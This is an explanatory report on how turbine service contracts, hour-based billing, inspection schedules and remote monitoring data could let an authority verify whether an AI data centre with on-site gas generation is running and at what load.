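# Turbine service agreements and remote monitoring as evidence that an AI facility is operating

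## Purchase, operation and load: what is being asked of the supplier

Companies that build gas turbines, gas engines and transformers often maintain or monitor them for years after delivery. A long-term service agreement is a multi-year contract under which the maker or another service firm inspects and repairs a machine, often for a fee that depends on how much the operator uses it. A machine may also have remote monitoring, which sends its sensor readings to a service company's monitoring centre, continuously or at intervals.

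AI companies have become customers for this equipment. The data centres that train and run large AI models can draw hundreds of megawatts (MW), and some now generate that power themselves instead of waiting for a grid connection. A government that wanted to track such facilities might therefore ask the companies that service the power equipment whether a site is operating and at what load.

The supplier would be asked about operation and load because sales records don't show whether equipment is running. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the data-centre industry, counts twelve suppliers that have each won more than 400 MW of American data-centre orders for on-site gas generation. An order doesn't show that the machines have been delivered, the gas connected or the halls filled with computers. Records of AI chips are similarly incomplete. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten,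 2026) cites counts by the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them but identified the buildings for only 15% of the total. Epoch AI looked only for large facilities, so a wider search would find more. Even so, knowing who bought the hardware doesn't establish where it is or whether it has been switched on.

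### Five facts that are easy to confuse

A turbine purchase is the weakest evidence that a facility is operating. It means that a contract exists and perhaps that the buyer has paid some money. Boom Supersonic, a company developing a passenger jet, has announced a contract to supply 1.2 gigawatts of turbines to the data-centre developer Crusoe, according to SemiAnalysis. Such a contract indicates planned capacity, but delivery can take years, and buyers can cancel, resell a machine or send it to a different site.

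"Equipment installed" means the machine stands at the site with its fuel line and wiring in place. It may not be the machine described in the paperwork. *Dark Gigawatts*, from the independent newsletter occamedge, contrasts the permanent power plant in permits and announcements for SpaceX's Colossus AI site with the temporary fleet of different, rented equipment that agency records show there. This is one newsletter's reading of the records and deserves some caution, but the same situation could plausibly arise elsewhere. The sales record for a rented turbine would list the rental company as the buyer and might not mention the AI site.

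An installed turbine may be running, or it may sit idle for months because the chips have not arrived or because the operator keeps it as a backup. Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi (2026), in *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers*, propose a building plan in which both conditions occur at the same site. Gas turbines and batteries come into service after about 24 months and supply all of the facility's power. The grid connection follows after 48 to 60 months, and the developer then retires some of the turbines and keeps the rest for emergencies. A purchase record would look the same in both periods, although the turbines work around the clock in the first and may hardly run in the second.

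Load is the electrical power a machine is delivering at a given moment, in megawatts. A running 30 MW turbine may be delivering 28 MW, 10 MW, or nothing during a test. Its fired hours, the hours it has spent burning fuel, increase at the same rate in all of these cases.

None of these four facts establishes what the computers are doing. A load of 100 MW could come from training a new model, answering users' questions, serving ordinary cloud customers, mining cryptocurrency, or heating the banks of resistors that engineers use to test generators. However, training on many chips in step alternates between computing and communicating about once a second, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) concludes, from a model of a data centre and its meter, that a power meter outside the operator's control can detect that rhythm. A turbine's service company may not hold readings fine enough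 to show it.

### How turbines and transformers work

At the front of a gas turbine, rows of spinning blades called the compressor draw in air and squeeze it to many times atmospheric pressure. Fuel, usually natural gas, burns in that air in a combustion chamber. The hot gas expands through more rows of blades and turns them. Part of the power this produces drives the compressor, and the rest turns a generator, in which a rotating magnet induces an alternating voltage in coils of wire.

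The generator delivers only as much power as something draws from it. When the computers draw more, the generator becomes harder to turn, the shaft starts to slow, and the control system admits more fuel to restore its speed. Because fuel flow and electrical output follow demand, readings from a turbine could carry information about a data centre. On a large grid, they cannot reveal one data centre's demand, since many power plants share the demand of millions of customers. At a site without a grid connection, the turbines' output equals the site's consumption, apart from losses on the way and power flowing into or out of batteries.

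Batteries supplement the turbines at AI sites because the power draw of a training run can swing within milliseconds, faster than the turbines can follow. Many of these turbines derive from aircraft engines, and the trade press, for example Data Center Frontier's *Aeroderivative Turbines Move to the Center of AI Data Center Power Strategy*, praises them for following rapid changes of load. However, Ghosh and colleagues give a ramp rate of only 10 to 15% of load per minute for the turbines they consider. Batteries with a response time of around 100 milliseconds make up much of the difference, and other equipment closer to the chips smooths the fastest swings.

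A transformer changes the voltage of alternating current. In its simplest form it consists of two coils around a shared steel core. Current in one coil creates a changing magnetic field in the core, and the field induces a voltage in the other coil. The ratio of the voltages equals the ratio of the numbers of turns:

V₁ / V₂ = N₁ / N₂

Power is voltage multiplied by current, and a transformer passes on nearly all the power it receives, so raising the voltage lowers the current proportionally. This reduces the heat lost in cables, which rises with the square of the current. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence at a gas-powered site. The generators produce electricity at 13,000 to 19,000 volts, one set of transformers raises it to 34,500 volts for distribution around the campus, and another lowers it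 to 480 volts in the data hall.

A transformer burns no fuel and has no shaft to turn, so "running" means less for it than for a turbine. It can be live, with voltage on its coils, while almost no power passes through it. But it can carry power from any source, so at a site that has moved from turbines to the grid, the transformers still carry the computers' load after the turbines stop.

### Why some AI sites make their own power

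On-site generation means power made at or beside the facility, so some or all of it never passes through a utility's meter. The main motive is to get power sooner. Newkirk and colleagues report that the wait for a grid connection exceeds five years in some American regions. They put the wait for new gas turbines at four to seven years across turbine models, but smaller turbines arrive sooner. Ghosh and colleagues estimate 18 to 24 months for turbines of roughly 30 to 40 MW, compared with 36 to 52 months for a main substation transformer and 48 to 60 months for the grid connection. Some of these small turbines come already assembled, and one mobile model of about 30 MW can be ready within a day of reaching the site.

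Newkirk and colleagues value an hour on one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, at its rental price of $2.40. At that price, a developer with 100,000 chips loses about $2.1 billion of computing in a year without power, and so will accept expensive electricity to start early. Gas is one way to do this, and solar panels with batteries are another. In the same analysis, they are the cheapest option in 85% of American locations once the cost of delay is included, and a site that uses them instead of gas has no turbine to service.

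### A site with ten turbines

A hypothetical site makes the distinctions easier to follow. It has ten 30 MW gas turbines, of which eight normally run and two stand in reserve. It has batteries but no grid connection.

Suppose the load is 200 MW, with each of the eight running turbines delivering 25 MW, and one turbine fails. The batteries supply the missing 25 MW at once while the other seven turbines climb to about 28.6 MW each, which takes roughly a minute at the ramp rates that Ghosh and colleagues give. One of the two spare turbines can start in about ten minutes and restore the margin. These spares are a normal part of the design, so an observer should not draw any conclusion from finding them cold.

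Estimates of a site's computing hardware depend on whether the observer knows what was purchased, what is running or what the load is. Newkirk and colleagues estimate that a facility with 100,000 H100s needs a power supply of about 131 MW, including cooling. At that ratio, the ten turbines purchased, which total 300 MW, suggest a site with up to 229,000 H100-equivalents (the number of H100 chips that would match its computing hardware). The eight turbines running can carry 240 MW, or about 183,000 H100-equivalents. The afternoon's actual load of 200 MW corresponds to about 153,000. These conversions are rough because the ratio describes peak demand with a safety margin, and average draw is lower. An authority with only the sales record would arrive at a figure about 50% higher than the load-based one.

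The example is favourable for supplier evidence because all the site's power comes from ten similar machines and no utility meters any of it.

### Why an authority would want to know

An authority that oversees AI development, such as a national regulator or a treaty body, would want to check that activity at declared sites, whose existence and purpose it has been told about, matches what the owners have reported. It would also want to find undeclared sites, which owners have kept from it. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, consider how to detect both the construction and the operation of unauthorised data centres. Sometimes the authority would need to confirm that nothing is running. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime in which owners switch off any hardware whose use inspectors cannot check, and inspectors continuously verify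 that it stays off. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest confirming such a shutdown from the site's power draw together with knowledge of its on-site generation.

A turbine's service company might know about on-site generation. The literature on verification comes close to this idea but does not develop it. Wasil and colleagues discuss energy monitoring through data on the electricity grid, and Scher and Thiergart add surveillance of off-grid generation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes one short entry on suppliers among its supplementary measures, on how public statements and private documents from companies that equip data centres could help reveal hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals, including those three papers, into categories.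 One category is power consumption monitoring. None covers service contracts, though the categories are broad enough that a proposal could mention such contracts in passing without the categories showing it. The argument below is therefore a reconstruction based on these general remarks and on how the turbine business works.

### The argument in seven premises

1. A service relationship exists. Some company other than the operator maintains or monitors the turbines. How often this is true depends on who owns, rents and repairs the equipment at actual AI sites.

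2. The relationship yields data on operation. The terms of long-term service agreements determine what a supplier learns from invoices, spare parts and site visits alone, and remote monitoring determines what it learns beyond that.

3. The data show load. A supplier may know that a turbine ran for 700 hours last month and have no idea how many megawatts it delivered. The test is which quantities the sensors on turbines and transformers measure, and how often.

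4. Load indicates something about computing. This turns on how the power draw of AI hardware varies with the work, and on how much else at the site uses electricity.

5. The supplier may pass the data on. Contracts, confidentiality duties and national laws on the control of monitoring data could each forbid it.

6. The data are reliable. Operators can disconnect sensors or alter readings, and a supplier has a customer to keep. The trustworthiness of the supplier's picture is a separate matter from its legal right to share it.

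7. The relationship survives a dispute. An authority needs the evidence most when relations are bad, which is also when a supplier may leave or the operator may shut it out. Russia, where Western makers withdrew service after 2022, offers the main historical test.

The full conclusion, that a supplier can tell an authority how much computing a site is doing, depends on all seven premises. If each premise held at nine sites in ten, independently of the others, all seven would hold at fewer than half of the sites (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). The nine-in-ten figure is invented, but the calculation shows that the conclusion can be unreliable even when each premise is plausible.

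The authority could still draw weaker conclusions after some of these failures. Without load data, the supplier could still confirm that the turbines are running. If load turned out to be a poor guide to computing, the authority would still learn that something at the site was consuming 200 MW.

The authority needs more evidence to confirm that a site is off than to confirm that it is running. A trustworthy record from one loaded turbine can show that the ten-turbine site is using power. To show that the site is off, the authority needs records for all ten turbines and some assurance that nobody has brought in a rented generator. A company contracted to service only eight of the turbines could truthfully report that all eight were cold while the other two delivered 60 MW, enough to power about 46,000 H100s.

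## What a long-term service agreement reveals without any live data

A turbine's blades and combustion parts wear out as it runs, so even a service company that receives no sensor readings has to know how long each machine has run before it can plan repairs or charge a usage-based fee. Over the years, the company accumulates hour counts, invoices, parts orders and inspection reports, and an authority could ask for any of them.

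### What operators buy, and who signs

Hanwha Power is an independent firm that services turbines built by GE, Siemens and Mitsubishi. Its *Long-Term Service Agreements (LTSA)* describes three agreements. Under the "frame agreement", Hanwha supplies parts and reconditions worn ones. Under the maintenance agreement, it also sends crews to inspect and repair the turbine on site, and manages the parts inventory. The full agreement adds a contract manager and remote monitoring, which customers with the smaller agreements can buy as extras.

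An operator with a parts-only agreement may do its own inspections, so the supplier may know little beyond what the operator orders. Under the most extensive agreements, the supplier guarantees results. GE Vernova, the power-equipment company spun off from GE, offers guarantees on availability, reliability, emissions and the length of outages (periods when a machine is out of service). A supplier that pays a penalty when a turbine is unavailable has to find out when it stopped and why, so these agreements probably generate the most records. GE Vernova says it has more than 2,000 gas turbines under long-term agreements in which it shares the maintenance risk.

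Agreements that include maintenance commonly run for ten years or more. GE agreed to maintain two aeroderivative turbines in Thailand for 12 years for $33 million (GE, 2013). Its agreement with the Thai chemical producer PTT Chemical covered nine turbines for 13 years (GE, 2010), and its agreement with the Indian power company GMR Energy was for 15 years (GE, 2010).

The customer is normally the company that owns or runs the power plant. This is often a power company, but PTT Chemical signed an agreement for turbines at its own chemical works. Its position is closer to that of an AI company with turbines beside its data halls. If a separate developer supplies the power, the service company's file may name only the developer. The file may also be in a different country from the plant. GE, for example, signed a long-term agreement for a power plant in Nanjing, China.

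Some owners bring the work in-house. Under Calpine's *Master Maintenance Services Agreement* (2004), an affiliate of Calpine, an American power producer, could take over maintenance that GE or Siemens had been doing at Calpine's plants. The affiliate billed by work order, so its invoices would record repairs rather than the turbines' operating hours. If an authority then asked GE or Siemens about the plant, their service files would probably be out of date.

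### Two contracts on file with the US securities regulator

The contract that AES Ironwood (1998) signed with Siemens Westinghouse covers two large turbines at a power plant in Pennsylvania. AES Ironwood pays by the hour. At the start of each month, Siemens Westinghouse bills it for the previous month's use of each turbine:

invoice = H × R × (1 + E)

H is the number of "equivalent base-load hours", a measure of running time that can count hard use as extra hours. R is $406.25 until the turbine's third scheduled outage and $337.68 after that. E is the proportional rise in US consumer prices since January 1998. The two companies kept the method for calculating H confidential.

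Anyone who has the invoice and knows the rate can calculate the equivalent hours billed. A bill of $292,500 before the inflation adjustment means 720 equivalent hours, the number of hours in a 30-day month. The count comes from AES Ironwood, which has to report each turbine's equivalent hours and equivalent starts at the end of every month. The starts help show how the hours were spread over the month. If a turbine logs 360 hours, one start suggests 15 days of continuous running, while 30 starts suggest twelve hours a day.

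Billed hours can exceed the hours a turbine has actually accumulated. If a scheduled outage comes before the turbine has accumulated 8,000 equivalent hours since the previous scheduled outage, Siemens Westinghouse bills as though it had reached 8,000. So an authority would want the monthly hour statements as well as the invoices.

The contract also produces records besides bills. The outage schedule assumes 8,000 equivalent hours and 100 equivalent starts a year, and if actual use changes the date of an outage, the companies sign a written change order. Siemens Westinghouse can take up to 52 weeks to deliver a new part, so AES Ironwood has to order parts about a year ahead. A Siemens Westinghouse engineer keeps a database of the parts and attends site reviews at least twice between scheduled outages.

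The hourly fee helps explain why makers value service. A turbine running 8,000 hours a year brings in $3.25 million at the first rate and about $2.7 million at the second, in 1998 dollars. Over 25 years, an operator paying the lower rate would spend about $68 million per turbine. Large gas turbines of that period sold for a few tens of millions of dollars, so service could bring in more than the sale did. Much of the money pays for parts and labour, but the maker also faces less competition than it did at the sale, because few other firms can make parts for its designs. Some gas engine agreements also charge by the hour. Staff at the City of Palm Springs priced one at $19.58 per engine hour plus parts.

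Invoices reveal less under General Electric International and Tenaska's *Long Term Parts & Long Term Service Contract* (1999), which covers six turbines at a plant in Georgia. Tenaska pays a fixed monthly fee for each turbine, whether or not it runs, plus charges for heavy use. At the end of each year, GE adds a charge if running time has exceeded 16 factored hours per factored start ("factored" again means weighted for hard use). It also charges each month for starts, after the first 24 per turbine in a year. The companies count starts with this formula:

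factored starts = 0.5 × N₁ + N₂ + trip adjustment

N₁ is the number of start-and-stop cycles below 60% load, and N₂ is the number of normal cycles at base load, the turbine's standard full output. A trip, or sudden shutdown, adds an amount that depends on the load when it happens. Under these terms, a turbine could run for 384 hours in a year, in 24 starts of 16 hours each, without changing the bill. A turbine that ran all year with only four starts would look idle on the monthly invoices until the year-end hours charge.

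But GE would know more than its invoices show. Its technical adviser visits the site at least once a month, and its staff have access to the operating logs. GE also guarantees 97% availability, and one company owes the other $200,000 for each percentage point above or below that. To settle the amount, the plant records the time, duration and cause of every outage, and a GE representative jointly certifies the record.

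The guarantee's definitions include the energy that the plant's customer requested and the energy that the plant delivered, both in megawatt-hours. If the parties to a full-service agreement measure availability by energy, the supplier can calculate the plant's average load from paperwork alone by dividing the energy delivered in a year by 8,760 hours. If they measure it by hours, the supplier learns only when each turbine was able to run.

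### From running hours to an inspection date

GE Vernova publishes its maintenance rules for large industrial turbines in a guide called GER-3620, now in edition P according to Combined Cycle Journal's *Are your GE B/E-Class hot parts and rotor*. Its inspection intervals are based on a baseline, the number of hours a turbine can run under standard conditions before an inspection. TWI's *What are the factors influencing maintenance intervals for gas turbines* gives typical baselines of 8,000 hours for the combustor, where the fuel burns, and 24,000 hours for the hot gas path, which includes the blades and other parts downstream of the combustor. A turbine that runs continuously reaches these limits after about 11 and 33 months.

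Harsh use shortens the interval. The operator converts actual hours into factored hours by counting an hour of harsh use as more than one. The ratio between the two totals is the maintenance factor:

maintenance factor = factored hours / actual hours

adjusted interval = baseline interval / maintenance factor

Williams, in *Updating calculations of maintenance intervals, factored hours*, gives the example of peak firing, in which the operator runs the turbine hotter than normal to get extra power. Peak firing has a maintenance factor of 2, which cuts an 8,000-hour interval to 4,000. Fuel type also matters, since oil is generally harder on the hot parts than natural gas.

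Suppose a turbine runs for 8,000 hours in a year, with 5,000 hours of normal running on gas, 2,000 on fuel oil and 1,000 at peak firing. If an hour on oil counts as 1.5 hours (an assumed value), the factored total is:

5,000 + (2,000 × 1.5) + (1,000 × 2) = 10,000 hours

The maintenance factor is 10,000 / 8,000 = 1.25, and the interval falls from 8,000 hours to 6,400.

Starts also cause wear, because the metal heats and cools each time. *Cyclic Peaking and Starting Factors* (2012), a paper from the American grid operator PJM, draws on an earlier edition of the guide to explain that GE counts starts and hours separately. The inspection falls due when either count reaches its limit. In the Tenaska contract, the hot gas path inspection comes after about 800 factored starts. A turbine that starts once a day and runs for eight hours would reach that limit in a little over two years, after only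 6,400 hours. One that runs continuously would reach the 24,000-hour limit first, perhaps with a dozen starts. Knowing which limit triggered the inspection helps an observer tell a turbine that carries a steady load from one that serves as a backup.

Other companies combine hours and starts into a single total of equivalent hours, which is harder to interpret. PJM lists a factor of 10 for starts of industrial turbines and 5 for starts of aircraft-type turbines. If a service company counted each start as ten hours, a statement of 700 equivalent hours could mean 700 running hours and no starts, or 500 running hours and 20 starts.

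The count shows almost nothing about load below the normal maximum. A turbine at half load often burns cooler and wears more slowly, but GE's guide makes no adjustment for this. Williams recorded exhaust temperatures on one GE turbine over 19 months and calculated that its part-load running justified maintenance intervals about 9% longer. Even if GE adopted his correction, a difference that small would be a poor guide to how many megawatts the turbine had delivered.

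### Engines that leave the site

GER-3620 applies to heavy-duty turbines, which stay on their foundations for decades. Crews service them in place by opening the casing and replacing parts. Aeroderivatives, the turbines derived from aircraft engines that are common at AI sites, have small ports through which technicians inspect them with a borescope, a thin camera on a cable. For major work, a crew can remove the whole engine and send it to a workshop, often installing a spare or leased one in its place so that the site loses little running time.

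GE tracks each engine through repair and uses its fired hours, along with the hours on individual components, to assess its condition. The fired hours cover every site where the engine has run, so an engine that reaches the workshop with 20,000 may have run for only 3,000 of them at the AI facility. To work out the facility's use, an authority would need the readings from the days the engine arrived there and left. The workshop visit would also provide physical evidence, because the engine is out of the operator's control and a specialist can compare its wear with the reported hours.

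Servicing may also become less frequent. Baker Hughes, which makes and services turbines, sells a maintenance programme for aeroderivative turbines that bases servicing on the engine's condition. The programme is meant to extend one inspection interval from 4,000 fired hours to 17,500, or from about six months to two years. It depends on remote monitoring, so the supplier receives sensor data while making fewer visits. An authority that could see only the visits would have less evidence that the turbines were running.

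### The ten-turbine site

Suppose the service company for the hypothetical site with ten 30 MW turbines bills for 70,080 actual fired hours in a year. One turbine running all year accumulates 8,760 hours, so an average of eight turbines were running (70,080 / 8,760 = 8). The operator may have kept the same two turbines in reserve all year, or rotated them so that each of the ten ran for 7,008 hours. Separate counts for each turbine would show which it did.

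The total of 70,080 turbine-hours also limits how much energy the site could have used. At 30 MW per turbine, it comes to at most about 2.1 million megawatt-hours, an average load of 240 MW. Because the bill is the same at any load, it can't show how far below that maximum the site ran. Eight turbines delivering 10 MW each would supply 80 MW, enough for about 61,000 H100-equivalents at the earlier ratio, or a third of the number at maximum load.

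An operator has some reason to avoid such low loads, because turbines burn more fuel per megawatt-hour at part load and a site that needs 80 MW could run only four of them. But a site without a grid connection has to keep extra turbines running in case one fails, and it may run well below capacity for months while the operator installs its computers. An authority could not tell from the hours alone whether the turbines were running at low load.

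### When an inspection comes late or early

Inspection dates allow a rough estimate of use even when nobody will hand over the hour counts. If the operator inspects on schedule, the share of the time that the turbine ran is:

share of time running = baseline interval / (maintenance factor × calendar hours between inspections)

Suppose a combustor inspection with a baseline interval of 8,000 hours takes place after 17 months, or about 12,400 hours. With a maintenance factor of 1, the turbine ran about 64% of the time. A shorter delay may not mean that the site slowed down. If the ten turbines take turns in reserve, each needs nearly 14 months to reach 8,000 hours, even when the site as a whole runs steadily.

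The weak point is the assumption that the operator inspects on schedule. An AI company in the middle of a long training run might prefer to keep a turbine going past its inspection interval. The contracts discourage this. Tenaska has to pay GE's extra costs if it materially delays an inspection, and AES Ironwood needs written consent from Siemens Westinghouse to exceed the interval. The supplier would have a record of the reason for a delay, but an outsider who knew only the inspection date could not tell a delay the operator chose from one caused by late parts.

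If a combustor inspection falls due after only six months, the turbine has run for at most 4,380 hours, so its maintenance factor must be at least 1.8. That would fit almost constant peak firing, which might indicate that the site is short of power. A breakdown is a more ordinary explanation for an early inspection. If one of AES Ironwood's turbines fails within 1,000 equivalent hours of a scheduled outage and needs the same parts as that outage, the companies bring the outage forward.

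### Delay, resolution and the cost of hiding a run

The records differ in how soon they would reach an authority and how hard they would be for an operator to falsify. The table assumes that the turbine runs continuously and that the supplier is willing to share its records.

| Record | When it appears | What it can establish | How an operator could hide running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly hour statement | Within about a month | Hours and starts for each turbine | Report fewer hours |
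| Engineer's visit | Every month to every six months | Whether the turbine is running that day, and the hour-meter reading | Stop the turbine for the visit and alter the meter |
| Combustor inspection | After about 11 months | That the turbine has had substantial use | Postpone it or hire another firm |
| Hot gas path inspection | After about 33 months | Years of use | Postpone it or hire another firm |
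| Order for major parts | 12 to 18 months before the work | That the operator expects to need them | Buy from another supplier |

The hour statement is the most useful of these but the easiest to falsify, because the operator supplies the number. Operators have a financial reason to understate their hours even when no authority is monitoring them. At AES Ironwood's initial rate, leaving out 1,000 hours would save about $406,000. The service company also has a financial reason to check the statement against the hour meter and the worn parts returned for repair.

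Hiding a full year of running would be difficult. The operator would have to find another firm to do the inspections and supply the parts, or run the turbines past the limits and risk a failure that stopped the computers. Hiding a short run would be much easier. If eight turbines ran for 90 days at a site the operator had declared idle, each would add 2,160 hours, about a quarter of a combustor interval. The run could be over before any inspection fell due, and an engineer might not be able to tell that much extra wear from normal variation. The remaining evidence would be the hour meter, or a site visit that happened to fall within those 90 days.

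## What remote monitoring measures on turbines and transformers

If the turbines in that 90-day run had working remote monitoring, the service company could have evidence of the run soon after the first start. The data could also show load, which running hours can't. How well the data show load depends on which signals are sent off site and how often.

### From the sensor to the monitoring centre

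Remote monitoring mostly copies readings that a turbine's control system, the computer that sets the fuel flow, already uses. For example, a thermocouple, a probe made of two joined metals that produces a small voltage when heated, measures the turbine's exhaust temperature. A wire carries the voltage to the control system, which converts it to degrees. The control system needs this temperature to keep the turbine from overheating, so the probe would be there even without a service agreement. According to GE's *Proactive support*, which describes monitoring for steam turbines, generators and boilers, the service needs no additional sensors.

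The reading then goes over a local connection to a collection computer on the site. When GE (1999) announced remote diagnostics for its aeroderivative turbines, its version of this computer, called the On-Site Monitor, could collect up to 1,000 parameters from each turbine, including sensor readings, alarms, trips and whether equipment was on or off. It also kept the last month of data, so the recent record would have survived a broken link to GE.

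Most of those parameters don't come from separate sensors. GE (2015) reported more than 100 physical sensors on a gas turbine, plus 300 "virtual" ones, values that software calculates from other readings. The other parameters are presumably settings, alarms and switch positions.

Security equipment separates turbines from outside networks. GE's *Cyber Security related Supplemental Information for Monitoring & Diagnostics (M&D) Products* (2021) recommends a filter that stops the On-Site Monitor from sending unnecessary traffic back into the control network. An operator can go further and install a data diode, which protects the turbines from attack without reducing what the service company receives. A diode typically has a light source on the plant's side and a detector on the other, so no signal can travel back. Waterfall Security's *Waterfall for GE OSM* (2023) advertises a connector of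 this general kind for GE's collection computer. Owl Cyber Defense, another vendor, describes a turbine maintenance service that uses data diodes to collect readings from more than 60 turbines at several sites.

The last stage is an encrypted connection to the monitoring centre. Siemens Energy connects to the plants it runs remotely through several independent links over cable, mobile networks and sometimes satellite, according to Power Magazine's *How Remote Operations Centers Are Reshaping Power Plant Operations*. For plants without a continuous connection, GE offers to analyse a one-off file of stored data, which would give an authority a history of the site but no live data.

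### How often the readings arrive

A turbine's control system can supply data faster than most monitoring requires. MatrikonOPC's *OPC Server for GE Mark VI (GSM)* advertises software that reads many signals at once from GE controllers, several times a second or faster.

*Mission Critical* (Kellner, 2018), an article GE published about its centre in Atlanta, reports that one million sensors across GE's fleet were producing 200 billion data points a day. That is 200,000 readings per sensor per day, or about 2.3 per second. But some of these readings went to computers at the machines, so the centre may have received fewer.

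The size of the archive suggests that it keeps even fewer readings. A GE fact sheet gives 600 terabytes of data for more than 220 million operating hours, or about 2.7 megabytes per hour. If each machine had 1,000 signals and each stored reading took up 8 bytes, the archive could hold one reading of each signal about every 11 seconds. Both assumptions are rough, and compression could make the true interval shorter. Readings every 11 seconds would be enough to follow a site's load through the day, but they would miss the once-a-second rhythm of AI training.

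In Power Magazine's *How Monitoring and Diagnostics Centers Benefit the Power Industry*, two GE managers explain that their centre's engineers receive millisecond data after an unplanned shutdown. In normal running, the centre's software updates a thermodynamic model of each gas turbine every five minutes and produces monthly reports on fuel efficiency. Siemens Energy offers quarterly expert reports, according to its *Remote Diagnostic Services (RDS)* (2022). An authority that received only the reports would have much less data than the supplier's engineers.

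### What the staff do with an alarm

The Atlanta centre uses software to run more than 300 kinds of analysis on the incoming data and compare each machine with a "digital twin", a computer model of how it should behave at its current settings. When the two differ by too much, the software puts the case in a queue. Technicians take the next case in the queue rather than each watching a particular plant. The technician checks that the sensor itself is working, since failed sensors are among the most common problems, and then either resolves the matter with the customer or passes it to a specialist, who may be in another country.

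The centre responds faster to a trip, aiming to advise the customer within 20 minutes on the cause and whether it is safe to restart. It allows five minutes to collect data and 15 to analyse it.

The GE managers estimated that customers were unaware of more than half the problems the centre found. In one case Kellner describes, the engineers detected a fault in a turbine bearing while the plant seemed to be running normally. The plant's staff doubted it until they opened the machine and found that the bearing was not getting enough oil.

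But the process is designed to find faults, so a turbine that carries a steady 25 MW for three months without trouble may never appear in the queue. In 2015, GE's analysts were handling more than 35,000 alarms a year from about 1,500 machines, or roughly two per machine per month. The load history would be in the archive, but an authority would probably have to ask someone to look it up. Staff wouldn't know that a site was supposed to be idle unless somebody had told them.

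### Monitoring and remote control

A company can receive a turbine's readings without being able to start, stop or adjust it. GE Vernova (2023) explained the difference in response to an information request from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid. Some customers let GE Vernova's engineers adjust combustion remotely. Those engineers must connect through a server in Georgia, even if they work abroad, and then through a "lockbox", a firewall that the customer owns and can switch on or off. An operator could therefore refuse remote access and still send readings out through a one-way link.

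Baker Hughes also tunes combustion remotely, and its engineers can connect to the operator's control screens when a customer asks for help. This access is occasional and for a specific job, and the operator still decides when the turbine runs.

Suppliers run a few plants remotely as well as monitoring them. Siemens Energy runs the Leipheim gas plant in Bavaria entirely from a centre in Erlangen and can bring it up to 300 MW within 30 minutes. Customers who move to this arrangement usually start with monitoring and hand over control in stages. Mitsubishi Power's *TOMONI HUB* describes a similar arrangement at the company's own T-Point 2 plant, which staff operate from Takasago in Japan. The supplier of such a plant would know the load because its own staff set it or watched it change, so its evidence would be stronger than that of a company that only receives readings.

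### Which signals show load

Generator output is the signal an authority would most want, because it measures load directly. Instruments on the generator's cables measure voltage and current, from which the control system calculates power:

P = √3 × V × I × PF

V is the voltage between two of the three cables, I is the current in each, and PF is the power factor, the fraction of voltage times current that delivers useful power. At 13,800 volts and a power factor of 0.9, a current of 1,162 amperes means an output of 25 MW.

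It is less clear whether the service company receives this number. Hanwha Power's *Intelligent Data* lists the signals the firm tracks, including turbine speed, exhaust temperature spreads, vibration and the pressure of the air leaving the compressor. The list includes neither generator output nor fuel flow. For generators, GE Vernova's *Data-driven decisions* mentions vibration, bearing temperatures and "transient behaviors". Both are sales pages, though, and may well omit signals that every customer takes for granted.

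GE's efficiency reports are better evidence. They concern a plant's heat rate, which is the fuel energy it needs for each unit of electricity:

heat rate = fuel energy burned / electricity generated

GE needs figures for both fuel and electricity to calculate a heat rate, so it almost certainly has the turbine's output for any customer who receives these reports.

When data on electrical output is missing, an analyst can estimate it from fuel flow. If a turbine burns fuel at a rate of 67.6 MW, measured as heat, and the analyst assumes it is 37% efficient, the estimated output is 25 MW. If the true efficiency is 35%, because the turbine is worn or running at part load, the output is 23.7 MW and the estimate is about 6% too high. The error grows at very low load because a turbine needs a good deal of fuel just to keep its compressor turning at full speed, even when it supplies no power.

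Shaft speed is a poor guide to load. A common type of generator turns at 3,600 revolutions per minute to produce the 60-hertz current used in the United States, and the control system holds it close to that speed whether the load is 5 MW or 30 MW. Many aeroderivative turbines have a second shaft that turns independently, and its speed generally rises with load. The manufacturer could use that speed to help estimate load, but someone without the design data would find it hard to interpret.

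Exhaust temperature shows clearly that a turbine is burning fuel. It also tends to rise with load, but many turbines have movable inlet vanes that reduce airflow at part load and keep the exhaust hot, so two quite different loads can produce much the same temperature. The pressure of the air leaving the compressor helps to distinguish these loads because it rises with airflow. A company with a good model of the turbine could estimate load from this pressure, the vane position and temperatures. Even the signals on Hanwha's list might therefore be enough, and an operator who wanted to alter the output reading convincingly would have to alter several other readings to match.

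Other signals record events. Monitoring software from Baker Hughes keeps running totals of fired hours, fired starts and emergency shutdowns, so Baker Hughes doesn't have to wait for the operator's monthly statement. The generator breaker is the switch that connects the generator to the site, and its position shows whether a running turbine can deliver power.

| Signal | What it shows about operation | What it shows about load |
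|---|---|---|
| Generator output | Whether the turbine is supplying power | Direct measurement |
| Fuel flow | Whether the turbine is burning fuel | Good estimate if the efficiency is known |
| Compressor outlet pressure | Whether the compressor is running | Estimate, with a model of the turbine and the air temperature |
| Exhaust temperature | Whether the turbine is burning fuel | Weak estimate by itself |
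| Generator shaft speed | Whether the generator is turning | Almost nothing |
| Breaker position | Whether the generator is connected | Zero when open, otherwise nothing |
| Fired hours, starts and trips | How much and how often the turbine has run | Nothing |

At the ten-turbine site, a record of generator output would show whether the eight running turbines were each delivering 10 MW or 25 MW, a difference that the bill for fired hours could not show.

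Data from all the turbines would also help explain a change in output. If one turbine trips, its output falls to zero while the others increase theirs to cover the loss. If the operator shuts down half the computers, the output of all eight turbines falls together towards 12.5 MW each, and the operator may then stop some of them to save fuel. A supplier that monitored only one turbine could mistake a trip for a shutdown of the site. The batteries obscure both patterns for the first few minutes.

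### The size of the monitoring centres

GE Vernova inherited the Atlanta centre from GE. GE managers told Power Magazine that the centre had a team of 100 people and monitored about 1,000 power plants, with 2,500 gas turbines and more than 500 steam turbines. A more recent GE Vernova job advertisement gives over 900 plants and 3,000 turbines, which is consistent with those figures if it counts both gas and steam turbines. The centre has grown since GE (2009) reported that it monitored more than 1,100 units. In 2015, it monitored more than 1,500 gas turbines and generators.

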